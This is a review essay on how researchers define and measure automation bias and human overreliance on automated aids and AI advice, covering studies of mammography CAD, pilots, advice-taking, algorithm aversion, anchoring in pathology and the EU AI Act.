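Researchers use "automation bias" for a way of deciding, for a pattern of errors and for the extra errors people make because they have an aid. Mosier and Skitka's phrase about replacing one's own search describes a way of deciding, and the definition used here follows it. In their 1998 study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues instead applied the term to the omission and commission errors that result from deciding this way. Skitka's first student experiment measured the extra errors by comparing how often people missed the same events with and without an aid. Some recent authors use the term more broadly. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations.

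The differences matter in two cases. In the first, a user accepts an aid's advice without reading the evidence, and the advice is correct. In the second, a user checks the evidence, remains unsure and follows the aid's advice, which is wrong.

| Meaning | Accepts correct advice unread | Checks, is unsure and follows wrong advice | What a researcher needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A way of deciding | Biased | Not biased, if they weighed what they found | What the person looked at and how they used it |
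| A pattern of errors | Not biased | Biased, if the evidence contradicted the aid | Whether the aid was wrong, what else was available and what the person did |
| Extra errors | Not biased | Biased only if they would have been right without the aid | How people decide without the aid |

Suppose the first user is a driver who follows a navigation app without reading any road signs. The directions are correct on Monday but wrong on Tuesday, when the driver passes a no-entry sign. The driver behaved the same way on both days, but if automation bias means a pattern of errors, the driver was biased only on Tuesday. As in Moray's point about complacency, a label for how someone behaves should not depend on whether they were lucky.

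Whether the driver is biased on Monday, when nothing has gone wrong, depends on what counts as a bias. Jovchevski and colleagues describe two philosophical views. The first treats bias as a way of coping with uncertainty by ruling out some possibilities in advance, which can be harmless or even necessary, while the second treats it as a systematic departure from a standard of correctness. Using the aid's output as a shortcut is clearly a bias on the first view, but on the second someone must also show that the driver should have read the signs.

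Jovchevski and colleagues count a response as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. This makes cases easier to identify, but it excludes the driver on Monday, who may be the best person to warn.

The second user could be a radiologist who examines a spot on a scan and puts the chance of a tumour at 40 per cent. A computer program then marks the spot. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the program marks 90 per cent of tumours and 10 per cent of healthy spots like this one, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the radiologist's. The chance of a tumour is then

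(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.86.

The radiologist should follow the program, and will be wrong about one time in seven. Each of those mistakes could count as a commission error, because the radiologist followed the program despite evidence against it. But the radiologist did search, and weighed the program's record against their own doubt, so the output did not replace their search or their judgment.

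A different radiologist might be nearly certain that the spot was healthy but order the biopsy only because a computer had marked it. The computer's output would then have replaced the radiologist's own weighing of the evidence.

Jovchevski and colleagues would class both as strong automation bias, in which people follow an aid despite knowing of evidence against it. (In the weak form, people never consult the evidence.) The researchers describe the strong form as an excessive and unwarranted transfer of trust that interferes with people's independence and their duty to use their own judgement. That description fits the second radiologist but not the first. A careful person would follow an aid against some of the evidence whenever the aid's record outweighed their doubts, so doing this does not show that the trust was excessive.

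The extra-errors meaning avoids these questions about what someone was thinking, but it applies only to averages, so it cannot show whether a particular radiologist would have been right without the mark. The result also depends on whether the researcher counts every event or only those where the aid failed.

### Cancers without a mark

In a much-discussed case from breast screening, experienced professionals made extra errors. In computer-aided detection (CAD), a program marks areas of a mammogram that may show cancer. The reader, usually a radiologist or a trained radiographer, decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The program's designers intended the marks to draw attention to places a reader might overlook, not to serve as a diagnosis.

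In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what readers do when the program fails. They chose 60 cases, 30 with cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the program had missed. It had marked only the wrong places on 11 of these and nothing on the other nine. Twenty readers examined the cases with the program's output.

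The readers recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers suspected the cases were too hard. They therefore showed the same cases to 19 other readers, who worked without the program. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Cases | With the program's output | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81 | 90 |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong places (11) | 53 | 66 |
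| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21 | 46 |
| Normal cases with marks (12) | 92 | 87 |
| Normal cases without marks (18) | 94 | 88 |

The largest difference was on the unmarked cancers, where correct decisions fell from 46 to 21 per cent. Some of these cancers were probably impossible to see. Six experienced readers reviewed them afterwards, and the researchers excluded six of the 30 cancers based on this review. On the remaining unmarked cancers, correct decisions still fell from 54 to 33 per cent.

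The researchers acknowledged a weakness in the comparison. They could not assign readers to the two conditions at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The group with the program contained twelve radiologists and the group without it only six, so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain why the first group did worse. But the groups may have differed in how readily they recalled patients, since readers without the program recalled more of the normal cases as well as more of the cancers. A few of them recalled two cancers that some of the reviewers could not see with a magnifying glass.

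A general difference in caution would not easily explain the whole pattern, though, because the gap was 25 percentage points on unmarked cancers and only 9 on correctly marked ones, where it was not statistically significant. But the unmarked cancers were harder, so caution could have made more difference there. A randomised experiment would be needed to measure how much of the gap the program caused.

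The readers had some reason to rely on the absence of marks. All 20 had taken part in an earlier trial of the program, in which a third of the cases were cancers. In that trial's sets, between about one in twelve and one in four of the unmarked cases were cancers, so a lack of marks was good evidence that a case was normal. In the new set, one in three unmarked cases was a cancer, and the researchers had not warned the readers that the program would do worse. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting.

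The earlier trial had found no significant effect of the program on average accuracy. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that readers made different decisions on the same case with and without the marks about 28 per cent of the time. Some of this was probably ordinary inconsistency. But when readers had been unsure about a normal case, they tended to move closer to the right decision with the program's help. Treating a lack of marks as reassurance may therefore have spared some healthy women a recall, even if it also caused readers to miss cancers in other cases.

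### One omission, two names

Alberdi and colleagues called the effect automation bias in 2004, but also suggested that the absence of marks may have made readers "complacent", so that they stopped searching too soon. Alternatively, they suggested, a reader might have noticed something suspicious but decided it was harmless because the program had not marked it.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) kept the term "automation bias" for a conference presentation, *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) wrote that complacency could not explain the effects, which could occur even among readers who said they mistrusted the program.

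The change of mind is partly about how "complacent" is defined. Here it means checking too little, so a reader who mistrusts the machine can still be complacent. That would be impossible if the word meant being content with the machine.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. By that division, missing a cancer that the aid didn't mark is complacency, and following a false mark is automation bias. Mosier and Skitka would count both as automation bias.

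Sorting errors by whether the machine gave a wrong answer or no answer is convenient, since anyone can see which of the two happened. But it leaves out what the reader did. The 2009 paper describes three ways in which the same cancer could go unrecalled:

- The reader stops searching early because there are no marks, and never sees the cancer. This fits both labels: the missing marks have replaced a search, and the reader has failed to check the program's work.
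- The reader sees the cancer and has decided to recall the woman, but changes the decision because the program marked nothing. This is automation bias if the missing mark replaced the reader's own weighing of the evidence. It is hard to call it complacency, because the reader did look.
- The reader has come to expect a mark on anything serious, and now needs to see stronger signs before recalling someone without one. The reader may be looking as carefully as ever. If the program catches enough other cancers, needing stronger signs may even be a reasonable way to keep the number of recalls manageable, and then neither label fits well.

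The table of correct decisions does not distinguish between these possibilities. An eye-tracker could show whether a reader looked at the cancer, and a record of the reader's opinion before and after seeing the marks could show whether the program changed it. Neither method would easily detect a gradual increase in how much evidence the reader required.

The differences matter for preventing the error. A hospital might require readers to record a provisional decision before they see the program's output. This could stop them from cutting their search short, but Alberdi and colleagues point out that it might not help readers who had begun to require stronger evidence. If the extra step put readers under more time pressure, it could even make them search less.

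## Overreliance: relying more than reliability warrants

When a reader misses a cancer that the program did not mark, researchers may disagree about whether to call the error complacency or automation bias. Calling it overreliance avoids that dispute, because the word implies only that the reader relied on the program more than they should have, whatever the cause.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. The term therefore covers both missing gauge faults, as people did in the 1993 experiment, and following wrong instructions, as Skitka's students did. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this will affect the people doing it, and it can encourage both misuse and disuse.

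Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on false alarms, which are common when designers don't account for how rare the danger is. Suppose a fire alarm detects 99 per cent of engine fires and goes off by mistake on 1 per cent of flights without a fire. If one flight in 10,000 has a fire, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. A crew that ignores the alarm will nearly always be right, but ignoring a real one could kill them.

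Overreliance is a judgement about behaviour that leaves the cause open. Someone who overrelies on a machine may be saving effort, deferring to it as an authority or following an employer's rule. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces misuse and disuse to several causes. For example, operators may not realise that they can choose between using the machine and doing the job by hand, or they may misjudge how well each would work.

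The term "overreliance" doesn't specify a mental process, so it can't explain an accident. The NTSB listed overreliance first among the probable causes of the Royal Majesty's grounding, but that finding doesn't explain why the officers relied so heavily on the GPS.

### Trust and reliance come apart

People may rely too much on automation because they trust it too much. Lee and See call trust "calibrated" when it matches the automation's capabilities, "overtrust" when it exceeds them, and "distrust" when it falls short of them.

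Besides being calibrated, trust should have resolution, meaning that it differs clearly between good systems and bad ones, and functional specificity, meaning that it distinguishes between a system's functions and modes. The Royal Majesty's officers had good reason to trust a GPS receiver with a satellite signal, but their trust lacked specificity because they went on trusting it in the same way after it had switched to dead reckoning.

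Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found no link between people's stated trust and their monitoring, although people who reported more trust would be expected to check less if trust largely determined reliance. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. In both experiments, more reliable automation made participants more trusting and worse at monitoring.

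This result does not show that trust caused the poor monitoring because, as Bagheri and Jamieson suggested, having few failures to find may itself discourage people from looking. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, which appears to describe the same two experiments, reported that operators with more trust and confidence in automation monitored worse overall. Bailey therefore disagrees with Bagheri and Jamieson about whether more trusting people monitor worse.

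Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. The average correlation across people was quite low. Where experimenters had varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. The correlation across people may be low partly because a short questionnaire and a handful of failures are noisy measures. Even so, a trust rating is a poor guide to how much a particular person will depend on automation.

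People can rely more on a source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports on interviews with students, who also thought aloud about answers from AI systems and human experts. The students doubted the AI's competence, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They had high trust in human experts but relied on them little. The paper attributes this to social barriers to asking a person for help, which AI systems largely remove. Since these students were already suspicious of AI, making them more so might do little to reduce their reliance on it.

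### Judging by outcome

To measure overreliance, researchers need a standard for how much reliance is right. They usually judge reliance by whether the recommendation turned out to be correct. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines over-reliance as accepting an incorrect recommendation and under-reliance as rejecting a correct one.

This standard is easy to apply, but it can count coincidence as reliance. If a person has already chosen the wrong answer and the aid then recommends the same one, the error counts as overreliance even if the person ignored the aid. Most researchers now ask people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

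Even when both decisions are known, researchers don't agree on what to call each case. Raees and Papangelis compare the traditional labels with those of two newer schemes, by Schemmer and colleagues and by Cabitza and colleagues. The table shows three of their eight cases.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional label | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
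| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

In the middle row, a person who corrects a mistake by taking good advice has relied appropriately under one scheme but "over-relied" under another. Readers comparing overreliance rates between experiments therefore need to check which scheme each experiment used.

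Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Their scheme removes the coincidences, but it still labels each act by whether the advice turned out to be right, which the person does not yet know when deciding.

The alternative is to judge the rule a person follows across many cases. By this standard, someone overrelies if they accept the aid's output more often than they would under the best rule available to them. Moray similarly judges complacency by how often people look rather than by what they happen to miss.

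### A hundred cases

Suppose that an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, a person working alone is right in 80, and nothing about a case indicates which of them is right. The person's best rule is to follow the aid every time, which means accepting 10 wrong outputs. Those 10 acceptances count as overreliance when judged by outcome, but not when judged by policy.

The outcome standard can also misidentify the direction of a person's mistake. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the aid's errors are unrelated to the person's. Then both are right in 72 cases, only the aid is right in 18, only the person is right in 8, and both are wrong in 2.

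They disagree in those last 26 cases. Suppose the person follows the aid in 15 of the 18 cases where it is right and in 7 of the 8 where it is wrong. The person gets 88 answers right, two fewer than the aid would have got alone, so they should have relied on it more. But judged by outcome, they over-relied nine times (on the 7 wrong outputs they switched to and the 2 they already agreed with) and under-relied only three times. A researcher looking at those counts might advise the person to be more sceptical, which would make the person's results worse.

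Now suppose the person can check the outputs, and that spending two minutes on each case would catch 8 of the aid's 10 errors and never cast doubt on a correct output. Checking all 100 cases would take 200 minutes, or 25 minutes for each error avoided.

Whether skipping the check is overreliance then depends on the stakes. If the aid sorts holiday photographs, accepting everything unchecked is still the best policy, because an error matters far less than 25 minutes of anyone's time. The same behaviour would be gross overreliance with an equally reliable aid that looks for tumours.

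The person might also do better by checking only the cases where they disagree with the aid. That means 26 checks, or 52 minutes. If a check still catches four errors in five, the person catches about 6.4 of the 8 errors among the disagreements, at roughly 8 minutes per error caught. But they have to form their own view of all 100 cases first. If that takes a minute per case, the time rises to about 24 minutes per error caught, which is hardly better than checking everything.

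The calculation treats the person's ability as fixed, but it may change. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes a finding that clinicians detected tumours less often in colonoscopies after several months of working with AI. Someone who follows an aid every time may not stay right in 80 cases out of 100 without it, which matters if the aid becomes unavailable or gets worse.

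### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned the idea of a best policy into a formal measure. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI when the two disagree:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own).

They compare this with the reliance level of a rational decision-maker, who sees the same case and both recommendations and chooses whichever is more likely to pay off. A person overrelies if their level is above the rational one and underrelies if it is below. In the example without a check, the rational level is 1, so overreliance is impossible. The person who followed the aid in 22 of 26 disagreements had a level of 0.85 and was underrelying.

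A person can also follow the aid the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Suppose those 8 errors are all on blurred images and the other 18 disagreements are all on sharp ones. The rational decision-maker follows the aid on the sharp images, overrules it on the blurred ones and gets 98 cases right. Someone who follows the aid in 18 disagreements chosen at random gets only about 87 right. They rely on the aid to the right degree, but they would have got more cases right by always following it.

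Guo and colleagues therefore divide the lost score into two parts. They first calculate the best score that anyone could achieve at the person's reliance level. The reliance loss is the gap between this score and the rational decision-maker's, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between this score and the person's own, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. To make experiments comparable, they divide both losses by the most that combining the person and the AI could raise the score above that of the better one alone.

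Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had encouraged overreliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was optimal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Helping these participants recognise which questions the AI got wrong could therefore have improved their performance much more than telling them to trust it less.

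In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that they would have done better in almost every condition by always following it. Even the rational decision-maker gained only slightly from having the human judgements as well. Counting every accepted error as overreliance would penalise these participants for following a nearly ideal policy.

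The rational decision-maker is a demanding standard, however, because they know how likely each recommendation is to be right in every kind of case, which real users rarely do. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues also estimated the rational score from the same data they tested it on, so it is an upper limit and may exaggerate the discrimination loss. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate. The method suits a designer who wants to know how much a team of person and machine could improve. It is a less fair test of whether a user was at fault, because fault should depend on what that user could have known.

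Their measure also requires the person to have an answer of their own. The reader who asked a chatbot for a source had no such answer, so there was no disagreement from which to calculate a reliance level. The formulas also leave out the time and effort of checking. The reader's mistake was to skip a one-minute search of a library catalogue, and judging whether that search was worthwhile requires a standard like the one in the example of 100 cases.

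### Deliberate overreliance

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, reviewed definitions of overreliance from different fields and found that they converge on three points: overreliance is typically unintentional, it comes from trust or expectations that don't match the system, and it produces measurable failures of judgement or oversight. Lee and See had likewise described misuse as inadvertent.

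Overreliance can be intentional. A consultant might know that one in ten AI summaries contains a serious mistake and still send one to a client unread to get home on time. If the client's losses count, the consultant relied on the summary too much despite knowing the odds. The claim that overreliance is unintentional does fit the Royal Majesty's officers, who did not know they were taking a risk.

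The consultant did not intend the mistake, as Ibrahim and colleagues could reply, but in that sense nearly all carelessness is unintentional. They also write that overreliance typically arises without any intent to offload responsibility, but the consultant wanted to offload the work. Their own definition includes "inappropriately delegating decisions", which people often do on purpose, and they list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI, similarly notes that people may delegate work to AI because it is convenient.

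People may slide into overreliance and know it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who had tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. He wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and joked that this was "not a recommended use".

The consultant is also an exception to the claim about mismatched expectations, because they knew exactly how often the summaries were wrong. The students who distrusted AI and used it anyway may be another exception.

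Definitions of overreliance that require a measurable failure judge reliance by its outcome. They exclude a consultant whose unread summary happens to be correct, just as some definitions of automation bias exclude a driver whose navigation app happens to be right. Researchers can observe failures more easily than people's policies for relying on a system, which may explain why definitions converge on failures. But an employer using such a definition can identify overreliance only after a failure, when it is too late to prevent it.

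Ibrahim and colleagues faced this difficulty in their own data. They had three language models label 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, and counted a case as overreliance only when all three classified it as reliance on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The number of such reports has risen as AI has spread. But the database contains only cases that went wrong or nearly did, so it can't show how often equally light checking was harmless, or even sensible. The models also had to assess what would have been "adequate" from reports that usually included the outcome.

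### Automation bias in law and policy

For Mosier and Skitka, "automation bias" meant a way of deciding. In recent laws and policy documents, it usually means overreliance.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The article calls both automation bias, although they differ. "Automatically relying" is close to Mosier and Skitka's idea of a shortcut, and someone can do it without relying too much. "Over-relying" means giving the system too much weight, which someone can do even after thinking hard.

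Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. They use the term to cover reduced vigilance, excessive trust, inappropriate delegation, and both omission and commission errors. One of their case studies, on the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, even concerns harm from a bias against automation, which Parasuraman and Riley would have called disuse.

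Accounts of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also merge automation bias with overreliance, though they word it differently. According to Inside Privacy, the report uses "automation bias" for people over-relying on AI outputs even when those are wrong. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as trusting AI results without enough scrutiny and despite contradictions. Inside Privacy's version is about behaviour and heise online's is about trust, although behaviour and trust are only weakly related.

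The merger may do little harm in a general warning. A hospital manager who reads any of these documents will learn that staff sometimes make mistakes by following machines, and that having a person in charge does not prevent this. Investigators using the broad meaning also don't have to guess what someone was thinking.

If "automation bias" simply means over-relying, explanations such as "She over-relied on the program because of automation bias" are circular. Under Mosier and Skitka's definition, the same sentence is a claim about how she decided, which evidence could refute.

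The merger also makes it harder to choose a remedy. Kahn and colleagues present the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, as a notable case of automation bias. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong. They may have done so because they never looked at the evidence, because they believed the computer could not be wrong, or because admitting a fault would have harmed the organisation. Better access to the evidence might help with the first cause but would do little about the last. Kahn and colleagues also quote a researcher who blamed management, not technology.

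The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists greater accountability among the remedies that researchers have proposed for automation bias outside AI. It also mentions "reliance drills", which organisations can use to monitor their staff for over-reliance on AI. Accountability made no significant difference to the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study, but it might well influence someone like the consultant, who weighed the risk and decided to take it. A drill could show that staff accept a planted error, but not why they accept it.

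The AI Act's remedy is to make people aware of automation bias, which should help most when they rely on a system without realising it. It is unlikely to change the behaviour of someone who relies on a system deliberately to save time. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act places the duty mainly on providers and so does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. It also argues that a duty to make people aware would be difficult to enforce. A court deciding whether an overseer had over-relied on a system would need to know how much checking the output warranted, and the Act's wording on automation bias sets no standard for that.

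## Automation bias compared with advice-taking, algorithm appreciation and obedience

Findings on advice-taking seem to contradict those on automation bias. People who receive advice in experiments usually give it too little weight, but students in Skitka's experiment followed about two in three of the wrong instructions from their automated aid.

### The advice-taking experiment

In the standard experiment, a person makes an estimate, such as a man's weight from a photograph, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise their own. Researchers measure the adviser's influence with the weight of advice:

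weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give the example of someone who first estimates 150, sees advice of 163 and settles on 155. The weight of advice is the change in the estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice, which here is 5/13, or about 0.38. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero.

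When the person and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, giving the advice a weight of *w* multiplies the person's average squared error by (1 − *w*)² + *w*². The best weight is therefore 0.5, which halves the squared error.

People given advice typically move only about 30 per cent of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. This underweighting, known as egocentric discounting, is the usual finding in the research that Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed in *Advice taking and decision-making*. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, attribute it to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. If the two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unbiased and independent, giving the advice a weight of 0.3 reduces the expected squared error to 0.58 of its original size, so the person still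 gets most of the benefit of averaging the estimates equally.

The same average weight on advice can result from very different behaviour. Himmelstein and Budescu model people as declining the advice, adopting it or compromising. An average of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30 per cent of the way towards the advice, or that three people in ten adopted it and the rest ignored it. Those three might be using the advice in place of their own judgement, while people who compromise still give their own estimate some weight.

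Both bodies of research can be right because their experiments differ. Participants in an advice experiment have already studied the photograph and chosen a number before they see the advice, so it can't replace their search. A cockpit aid may give its answer before the pilot has looked at anything else, and the pilot may be busy with other tasks.

Experiments on automation bias focus on cases where the aid fails, whereas experiments on advice-taking usually average over good and bad advice. Someone can give a good adviser too little weight overall and still follow some of its mistakes.

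### Preferring an algorithm's advice

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people respond differently to the same advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. In their first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. The advice was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that had processed their guesses.

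The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the label mentioned an algorithm and 0.30 when it mentioned only people. Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. They also found it when people forecast songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive (0.38 against 0.26). They asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list on judgement and decision-making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

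Participants' preference for an algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. When choosing whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88 per cent chose an algorithm over another participant, but only 66 per cent chose it over themselves.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it less weight than would be ideal. Logg and colleagues showed this in a study of 671 people, who received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates.

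If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight to give the average of *n* other people's estimates is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.5 for one person and 0.997 for 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they fell short of the ideal by 0.26 with the person and by about 0.66 with the algorithm. They gave more weight to the better source, but much less than its quality warranted. However, the description did not explain that the algorithm averaged the estimates, so some caution was reasonable.

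*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of work with AI, reports that people and AI together tend to do worse on judgement tasks than the AI alone. Underweighting could help explain this pattern, but people would also produce it if they followed the AI in the wrong cases, as many did in the experiments that Guo and colleagues analysed.

Experts may take even less advice than the general public. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals, who put little weight on advice from either an algorithm or other people. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than members of the public, who gave it more weight.

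In Mosier and colleagues' study of airline pilots, the more experienced pilots missed more of the automation's failures. Experience should have protected them if automation bias and taking too little advice were opposite ends of one scale. The professions and tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but an expert could plausibly be stubborn about an opinion already formed and still leave routine monitoring to a machine.

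### Losing faith after an error

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how seeing an algorithm make mistakes contributes to this tendency. Participants in five studies forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. In four of the studies, before participants chose, the researchers showed some of them the model's results, some the human's, some both and some neither.

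The human forecasters' average error was larger than the model's in every study, by 15 to 29 per cent in forecasts about students and 90 to 97 per cent in forecasts about states. Yet participants who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen the model beat the human, although in one of the four studies that difference was not statistically significant.

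In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. People's average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 if they had seen no results and 2.47 if they had seen only their own results, but this difference was not significant.

One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and feel let down when they aren't. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, those who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. In fact, the model got 6 right and people got 2. Those who had seen the results expected about half as many correct rankings, 15 from the model and 8 from themselves. Because expectations were lower by a similar proportion for both, disappointment alone doesn't explain why people turned against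 the model but not against themselves.

Findings of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are compatible. Logg and colleagues did not tell their participants how accurate the algorithm had been in the past. They point out that people in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies who had also seen no results either preferred the model or were about evenly divided.

In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, algorithm aversion leads to disuse and automation bias can lead to misuse. The same person may be prone to both, because an aid's errors can put people off only if they notice them. Someone who accepts an aid's output unchecked will miss many of its errors and may go on accepting it.

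### Anchoring on a number

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen, even if the number is irrelevant. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65.

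Nobody thought the wheel's number was informative about the United Nations, so anchoring doesn't require a machine, expertise or trust. Unlike automation bias, it can affect someone who has searched for the evidence and weighed it themselves.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tried to measure both in pathology. They asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

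The researchers measured automation bias using a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, the level needed for direct DNA sequencing. They counted cases in which an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold but the second estimate and the AI's prediction were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. In 29 others, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct side, in agreement with the AI.

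Switching to the AI's side of the threshold therefore did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The AI can therefore look harmful if only the threshold matters, but helpful if the exact percentage matters.

The 7 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. The 560 assessments include some where this error was impossible, because the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate would be higher as a share of the cases where the error was possible. But some experts may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI.

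Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by calculating how well an expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction each predicted the expert's second estimate. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44. The weight of the AI's prediction was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

These weights are weak evidence of anchoring, because the AI could get a substantial weight even if the experts had ignored it and judged each image afresh. If the AI's estimate and both of the expert's estimates were equally accurate, with unrelated errors, the calculation would give the AI and the first estimate equal weights. Those weights would be close to 0.5 if the images varied widely, because both estimates are clues to the true percentage. The countdown could also raise the AI's weight without any anchoring, by making the experts' first estimates less accurate.

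Experts probably repeat some of their own errors, which would give the first estimate more weight than in this example. The drop in average error also suggests that the AI influenced the experts. A comparison group that judged the images twice without the AI would show how large that influence was.

Even if the weight of 0.44 is real, it is not necessarily a bias, because it is close to 0.5, the best weight to give an adviser as accurate as oneself. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as an aspect of automation bias, but an expert who examines the image and then moves partway towards the AI's answer has not substituted that answer for their own search. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, much like the national security professionals.

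### Obeying an order and believing an expert

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had volunteers at Yale University give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told them to continue. In the first published experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the highest level, marked 450 volts. Many protested or showed severe distress but continued.

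In these experiments, deference to authority meant obeying someone because of their position, even against one's own judgement. In one variation, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, and only about one volunteer in five continued to the highest shock. The experimenter knew as much about the shocks as before, so the drop in obedience shows the effect of his presence rather than his expertise.

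The experimenter's expertise may still have played a part. He assured volunteers that the shocks would cause no permanent damage, and they had some reason to believe a scientist about that. Volunteers may therefore have pressed the same switches for different reasons. Some may have been persuaded by his assurance, while others may have thought the shocks were dangerous and obeyed anyway.

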